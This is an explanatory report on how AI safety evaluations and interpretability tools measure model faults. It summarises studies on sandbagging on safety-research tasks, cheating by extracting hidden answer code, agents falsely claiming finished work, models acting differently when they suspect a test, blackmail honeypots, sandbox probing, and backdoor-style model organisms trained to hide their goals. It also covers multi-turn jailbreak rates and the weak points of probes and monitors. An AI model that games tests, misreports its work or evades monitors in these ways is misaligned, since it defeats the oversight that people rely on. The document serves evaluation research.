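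OpenAI's recent tests of its model GPT-6 Astra support the argument that a test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability. The company's researchers wrote matched coding tasks and presented them either as safety research or as capabilities work, according to a report quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi (*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. Whatever the cause of the gap, a tester who used only the safety version would have understated the model's ability by more than a third, and even 16% is only a lower bound. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence of strategic underperformance. The model may have found the tasks dubious without openly refusing them.

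Misuse still seems comparatively easier to assess, but the assessment depends on testers outdoing attackers, who have no deadline, and testers often get very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its public release. A standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

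The claim about propensities has held up worst. Evaluators now measure them routinely, if imperfectly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of any long-term goal. Barnett and Thiergart's narrower warning about honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, has held up better. They wrote that although bad behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates a fault, good behaviour is not robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated model might recognise the set-up. By 2026 models often recognised such set-ups.

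The most direct remedy for weak elicitation is fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of the model on examples of the dangerous task and then test the copy. This gives testers an advantage over attackers, who usually cannot fine-tune the model unless they have its weights. Developers also test variants that hold back less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports using a variant with reduced safety training to measure how effectively the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Fine-tuning needs examples, however, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can supply them for known kinds of security flaw but not for kinds that no human has discovered.

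### Tests unlike real use

Even a model that shows everything it can do may behave well on test questions and badly on real ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) deals with this problem. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether an answer makes harm more or less likely. One of its examples matches the situation of the medicines assistant: a user asks about the appropriate dose of a drug and means no harm.

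Many tests count refusals. An assistant that refused every question about doses would get a perfect score on such a test but would be useless to a parent who needed to know how much paracetamol to give a child. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would also score well even though a person in crisis may need empathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance.

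Its other main criticism is of tests that score a single answer to a single prompt. In one of its examples, a user asks questions that seem meant to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be innocent, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth."

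Cisco, which sells security products, measured this difference on 15 closed models from five companies. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% when the attacker sent one prompt, and from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could adapt over a conversation. The table gives some of the results listed in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco's conversations averaged about five prompts, so the last column gives the success rate expected from five independent tries at the single-prompt rate.

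| Model | One prompt | Whole conversation | Five independent tries at the one-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99.5% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, extra attempts alone could account for the whole rise. GPT-5.4 did about twice as badly as extra attempts would predict, which suggests that escalation weakened its safeguards. Nova Micro, an Amazon model, did much better in conversation than on single prompts, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length. The comparison is rough because messages within a conversation are not independent. The sample was also small, averaging fewer than 100 conversations per model, which leaves a margin of about seven points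 either side of a figure like 16%. Still, a buyer would rank these models differently depending on which scores they used. Single-prompt scores put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Micro last, while conversation scores put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4 and Nova Micro ahead of Gemini and Grok.

Small differences in set-up can matter as much as the length of the conversation. Anthropic's Siren test gives a model routine tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, with something useful left outside it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach things there, in 21% to 32% of runs, though they rarely misused what they found. When the operator's standing instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the figure fell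 to about 2% or less. Both rates depend on the model's instructions, and each could be accurate for some real users, since some operators will spell out the rules and others won't.

Mallen told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that moving from a single model to a larger system adds sources of variation, and that moving to several agents working together adds more. Conrad Stosz, of the research nonprofit Transluce, still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. A test that imperfectly resembles real use is weaker but still has some value, and researchers can measure how much weaker it is.

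One remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so that conversations can develop differently each time. Anthropic fails a model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point in such a conversation. Tests built from real use are more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* extends the simulated-deployment method to agents, which are models that act through software tools. Each new model takes over a recorded session at the same point, and another model simulates the tools' replies using a snapshot of the code and a record of what the tools originally returned. Testers no longer have to guess what people ask for, but old sessions cannot include uses that nobody has tried yet or an attacker who adapts to the new model's replies.

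### Scoring that changes the answer

A realistic test still needs someone to decide which runs passed. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its usual set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

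METR worked out the horizon under three scoring rules:

- Cheating counts as failure: about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- METR discards the runs with cheating: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Cheating counts as success: over 270 hours.

Each rule depends on an assumption that the data cannot settle. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding an answer as equal to working one out. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

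METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best models of the time. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but said their review did not change its conclusions.

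AI models now often score tests for harmful answers. Anthropic notes that such judges can miss harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer. A judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Checking by hand helps, but people make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and at first thinking the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

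Scoring the same runs several times is the best remedy so far. Testers can apply different rules, as METR did, or compare automated verdicts with those of human experts, as Anthropic recommends. The spread shows how much a result depends on the scoring. METR's three rules gave estimates more than twentyfold apart, so a reader knows not to rely on any of them. But rescoring can only reclassify behaviour that somebody noticed. A run with undetected cheating counts as a success under all three rules, and judges who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong verdict.

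### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It threatens every estimate that carries a failure rate over from a test to real use, because such estimates assume that the model behaves alike in both. Two quantities decide how large the error is. Let *a* be the share of test runs that the model takes for a test, and *b* the share of real uses that it mistakes for one. Let f_T be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test, and f_R its failure rate when it does not. Then

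failure rate in the test = a·f_T + (1 − a)·f_R

failure rate in use = b·f_T + (1 − b)·f_R

error = (a − b)(f_T − f_R)

Suppose the medicines assistant recognises 60% of tests, mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, and fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 3% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate will be 1.8% in testing and 2.8% in real use. Adding more test questions will make the 1.8% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 2.8%. The formula assumes that recognised and unrecognised situations are otherwise alike, which they may not be. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the two rates will be equal, however often it recognises tests.

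Most published figures concern models' recognition of tests, and they are rising. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge score how far the model's awareness of a test shaped what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of that model's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), also reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that an outside research lab found Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US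 counterparts within months.

cheema objects that Anthropic's system card says almost nothing about the other quantity, how the awareness changes behaviour. A reader who learns that awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts cannot tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because without f_T − f_R nobody can correct the test result.

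Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI behaved on a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. It also reports that all six behaved worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect them to behave better.

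The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, which calls for ignoring such text. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong objective substantially raised or lowered its success rate. They caution that they could match test and real situations only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the finding means that evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI adds that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank them.

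peralice found a change in the more worrying direction. In one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a single line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line did more than announce a test. It told the model that its behaviour was what the test measured.

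Older models show such effects too. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten of them. The researchers gave each model a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy, and told it either that someone might monitor its answers or that nobody would. Obedience to the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

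The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to its tool for automated audits, added measures to make scenarios more convincing, and UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that imitate how AI companies use models internally. However, OpenAI says that an environment that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can reveal a test even when it is built from real sessions. OpenAI has therefore begun tracking the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. Measuring that gap makes it possible to correct test results for common behaviour, but not for failures that are too rare to have appeared in real use or that the company's monitors missed.

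As models get better at recognising tests, good scores become harder to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan caught GPT-6.2 Astra gaming the scorer in 0.8% of runs, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's low figure may well reflect better training, but OpenAI says the model also shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. METR anticipated this problem in June. It took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's faults because they were fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported them. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It thought ordinary testing before release could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

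## What tools that look inside a model can detect

A model that hides a fault whenever it recognises a test can give the same answers as a model without the fault. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many questions the testers ask. But the two models have different weights and probably compute different numbers on the way to those answers. Someone who could read the numbers might tell the models apart, which is why people hoped that internal inspection would detect faults that behavioural tests miss.

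In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that looking for deceit by talking to a model is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. He wanted an equivalent of an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

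Even a working scan of this kind would not guarantee that a model is safe. Hospital scanners miss some tumours and flag some harmless shadows, and doctors need to know how often each error happens. A scan of a model also has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, and researchers have begun to measure both for the simplest tool, the linear probe.

### How to build a linear probe

Investigators use a probe to look for traces of a concept they have chosen in advance, such as deception, in a model's activations. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one to catch AI agents that mislead users about what they have done.

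The first step is to collect labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues had agents carry out simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, with obstacles such as a corrupted file or an official-looking notice that conflicted with the user's request. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every message the user wanted gone. An AI judge compared each agent's report with the log of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled the report honest or deceptive. Real examples of omission and evasion were scarce, so the researchers had another model write more from 12 templates.

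Next, the investigator records activations. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and saved its activations at one layer for each word fragment the agent had written. Each fragment yields a long list of numbers, h.

The third step is to fit a classifier. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, chooses a weight for each number in h, together with a constant b, so that the formula below gives high values for deceptive examples and low values for honest ones:

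probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, and w·h means multiplying each activation in h by its weight and adding up the results. The probe is called linear because it only adds weighted numbers. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

The investigator then sets a threshold, the score at which the probe flags text. A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest text. Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds at which the probe would flag 1%, 2% or 5% of harmless turns (single steps in an agent's run).

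Finally, the probe scores new text. In this study, a run's score was the highest score of any fragment in it, so one suspicious phrase was enough to flag the whole run.

Gemini models wrote the runs in the final test, and GLM-4.7-Flash only read the transcripts. The experiment therefore shows that one model's activations carry a signal of deception when it reads another model's transcript. It cannot show whether the deceiving model's own activations would reveal a lie that left no trace in the text, which was the original hope.

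### How much deception probes catch

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tested probes on realistic scenarios in which a model concealed something. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that these probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

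Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, well inside that range, but it caught far fewer cases at the strictest threshold. The table shows how many deceptive runs it caught, and how many a combination of three probes caught when it also covered omissions and evasive wording.

| Share of harmless turns that set off an alarm | False claims caught | Deception of any kind caught |
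|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 7 of 39 (18%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74%) |

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect few deceptive runs, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms to be practical. If a probe detects only 19% of deceptive runs, its failure to flag a run lowers the odds that the run was deceptive by less than a fifth.

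These figures are rough. With only 37 positive cases, the true detection rate at the strictest threshold could be from about 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also counted detections per run but false alarms per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. The high AUROC would be hard to reach with that many false alarms, so they probably cluster in fewer runs. A buyer of such a monitor would still need to know the false alarm rate per run.

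The two studies used different models, texts and ways of counting false alarms, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap between 95% and 19%. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work, including the *Liars' Bench* benchmark, in which the performance of lie detectors varied with the setting and the type of lie. A probe's measured sensitivity therefore applies to the kind of deception and the setting it was tested on, and a developer who uses the probe elsewhere has to measure its sensitivity again.

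Probe accuracy also varies with the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models of different sizes. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of those larger models trained to reason at length. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another that still separated the two kinds of argument. They found 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. Having many directions gives a detector several chances to pick up deception, but it also suggests that no single direction is the model's "lie signal".

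A probe trained to detect deception may instead track something that merely accompanies it. If most of the deceptive examples in its training data were claims to have finished a task, it might learn to detect claims of success. Probes find correlations in activations without identifying what causes the model's behaviour, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists this among the field's unsolved problems.

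### When deception is rare

Suppose the medicines assistant gives a million answers a day and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. Its developer installs a probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about as good as the 2025 study reported.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
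| All answers | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The probe raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 95, or fewer than 1 in 100, are right. An alarm is still very informative because it multiplies the odds of deception by 95, but that only raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:105.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the developer does with the alarms. Blocking every flagged answer would stop 95 deceptive answers but also 1% of honest ones. If people read the flagged answers instead, they would find 95% of the deception by reading 1% of the traffic, but at five minutes per answer this would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. An auditor who only wants to know whether the assistant ever deceives its users could stop once a human reader confirmed one alarm.

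For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. By the rule of three, showing that a probe is that accurate would take about 31,500 honest answers in a row without an alarm. A second probe with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged answers, would leave about 190 alarms, 90 of them right. That calculation assumes that the two probes make independent mistakes, but probes trained on similar examples are likely to wrongly flag the same honest answers.

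### Superposition

A probe can find only what its builder thought to label. To discover faults that nobody had thought of, researchers would need to start from the network and examine what each of its parts does.

Neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up the activations, are the obvious place to start. Amodei recalls that researchers who studied image models found neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car. They could trace how the car detector drew on wheel detectors. His colleagues later found a few such neurons in language models, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

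The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features, or concepts, than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. Two neurons, for example, define a plane with room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share that plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the activation points in that feature's direction, which distinguishes it from the other two for the rest of the network. When all three are equally active, they cancel out. The arrangement works only if features are rarely active together, and most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons.

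If the hypothesis is right, an examiner who checks the medicines assistant neuron by neuron may never find one that stands for deceiving a user, even if the model represents that concept clearly.

### Sparse autoencoders and their gaps

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. In a common form, it computes

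f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where f lists how active each dictionary entry is, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers, or another AI model, then name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

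Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Some clearly affect behaviour. When the company amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million are about 3% of the total, and an auditor who found no features for deception among them would have checked very little of the model.

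A longer list would help, but Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons it would still have gaps. One is that autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with a version rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute, so the dictionary had evidently left out something the model was using. Researchers can partly predict these errors from the original activations, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some kinds of structure.

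The dictionary's contents also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on general text usually have no good entry for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat conversations do. A dictionary might just as easily lack an entry for a concept that a model used only when it had a chance to deceive someone, because such chances would be rare in any ordinary collection of text.

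Even an entry with a clear name can miss cases that the name covers. An autoencoder may learn an entry for words beginning with "e" that does not activate on "elephant", because a separate entry for elephants has absorbed that case. Similarly, a "deception" entry could be inactive because a more specific entry has absorbed the case in question.

The most basic difficulty is that researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so they cannot check whether a list of a model's features is complete. Even a complete list would not explain how the model uses those features. Researchers have traced some of the steps. For example, when a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. But Amodei says people have found only a small number of such circuits by hand, and he expects models to contain millions.

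### Autoencoders against simple probes

An autoencoder takes much more compute to train than a probe, so researchers have asked whether it detects known concepts any better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes, under deliberately difficult conditions. The autoencoder features failed to capture complex concepts and performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data. Some early results favoured the autoencoders, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers put as much effort into the simple methods. Seth and Sankarapu cite several later studies in which autoencoders also did worse than linear probes, and one in which they did worse than random baselines.

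The result makes sense for a concept that the investigator can already label, because a probe is trained on examples of that concept and can use the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The comparison is less informative about the search for unknown faults, where there are no labels to train a probe on. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* explicitly does not reject autoencoders altogether. It notes slight gains with newer designs and cites a modified method that beat the probes it was tested against on safety data, although those were basic probes that read only one word fragment.

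### Reading words the model has not written

The strongest results of 2026 come from the Jacobian lens, which needs neither labelled examples nor a trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

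The lens relies on a measurement of cause and effect. If someone nudges an activation at layer ℓ, the nudge travels through the remaining layers and changes the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each small nudge changes each final activation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

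Averaging across texts removes effects specific to one text and keeps the model's general tendency to output a word. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the step the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores.

Researchers can test whether the words on the lens's list affect the model's answer by changing them, whereas a probe shows only correlations. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

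Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. By the rule of three, that result alone would put the rate below about 1.7%. But while the model was still reading the emails, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words from the model's activations and reran the test, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

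For one model and one scenario, this measures how much awareness of a test changes behaviour, a quantity that cheema found missing from Anthropic's system card. It also exposed a tendency that the behavioural test had missed. However, the 7% is not a forecast of behaviour in real use, because deleting directions puts the model into a state it would never otherwise be in. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

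In the original version of the same test, the lens's list also included "leverage", "blackmail" and "murder", yet the model behaved well every time. A monitor that treated "blackmail" as proof of intent would have raised false alarms. The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they are related, so the word may appear whether the model is planning blackmail, rejecting it or noticing that someone has set a trap.

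Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. Its lens readings included "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions such as simple sums, while those of a comparison model without the fault never did. The other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its readings far more than in those of a clean version. On requests that did not involve code, the lens showed nothing unusual, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed the fault. The researchers knew what the faults were when they chose which words to count. An auditor of a new model would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among dozens of harmless words, without knowing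 that they mattered.

Some of a model's processing bypasses the lens. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations, and it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It was still using its knowledge of Spanish, through processing that the swap did not affect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might also become automatic enough to bypass the lens.

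Neel Nanda, who leads work on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, he predicts that the lens will be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting explanations investigators had not considered. He expects many false positives and does not expect the lens to flag everything important, which he says basically no existing interpretability technique does. The lens found signs of both planted faults, but two successes are too few to estimate how often it would find others.

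## Testing the tools on models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how often a tool finds faults only if they know which models have them. Nobody knows whether a newly trained model has faults, so researchers plant one and ask colleagues who don't know what it is to investigate. This exercise, called an auditing game, provides the positive control that Kaur says testers need to measure sensitivity.

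### How an auditing game works

One team, usually called the red team, trains the model organism. To plant a fault in the medicines assistant, the team might train the model on conversations in which an assistant quietly favours one manufacturer's drugs, or on invented documents that describe such an assistant. The team then checks that the trained model shows the fault more often than the original did. Such models often admit to the fault when asked, which would make it too easy to find, so the red team may also train the model to deny it.

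The investigators, or blue team, receive the model with a time limit and a fixed kind of access. With black-box access, they can only send text and read what comes back. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and activations, and in some games they can search the training data. Some red teams include models with no planted fault, so that a blue team can't win by reporting a fault in every model. The blue team submits a final answer, and someone who knows the truth scores it.

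The share of faulty models that the blue team identifies estimates sensitivity, and the share of sound models that it wrongly flags as faulty estimates the false-positive rate. Both figures depend on the combination of tools, people, access and time. To isolate one tool's contribution, researchers must play the same game many times with and without it, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives this as one reason to have AI agents investigate instead, since researchers can start many of them from the same state.

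### One hidden goal, four teams and an agent

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking audits with games in which investigators look for a planted fault. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to keep that goal secret. Four human teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them detected the goal.

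That suggests a sensitivity of 75%, but with only four teams the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four also studied the same model, so the result concerns a single fault. But this was the only one of Anthropic's major exercises in which researchers worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover, according to the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview.

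Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Data search and interpretability were key to these successes. The researchers warn that the result may be unrepresentative because they also used this game while developing the agent.

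The researchers built two more agents for other parts of an audit. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The sample is again small, and the result is consistent with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. They had planted these ten behaviours through written instructions to the model, without any training. The 2026 risk report says the agent succeeded with no human participation, but the original account adds that it succeeds by producing many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person must then review.

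### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted enough planted faults to compare tools statistically. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

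The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it listed ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The experiment had 13 set-ups with 16 runs per model in each, for a total of more than 11,000 runs. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the fault |
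|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts from a helper model that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

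The three best tools need no access to the tested model's internals. Each uses a second AI model to write a wide variety of inputs, run them all and return the results. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

White-box tools, which look inside the model, helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. In the easiest set of models to audit, an agent using only chat found it in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found it in 8, because the tool showed active features for AI governance and this prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. With two of the black-box tools, it reached 15. The average success rate on that set of models was 46.9% across all the white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against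 confession, the white-box tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone.

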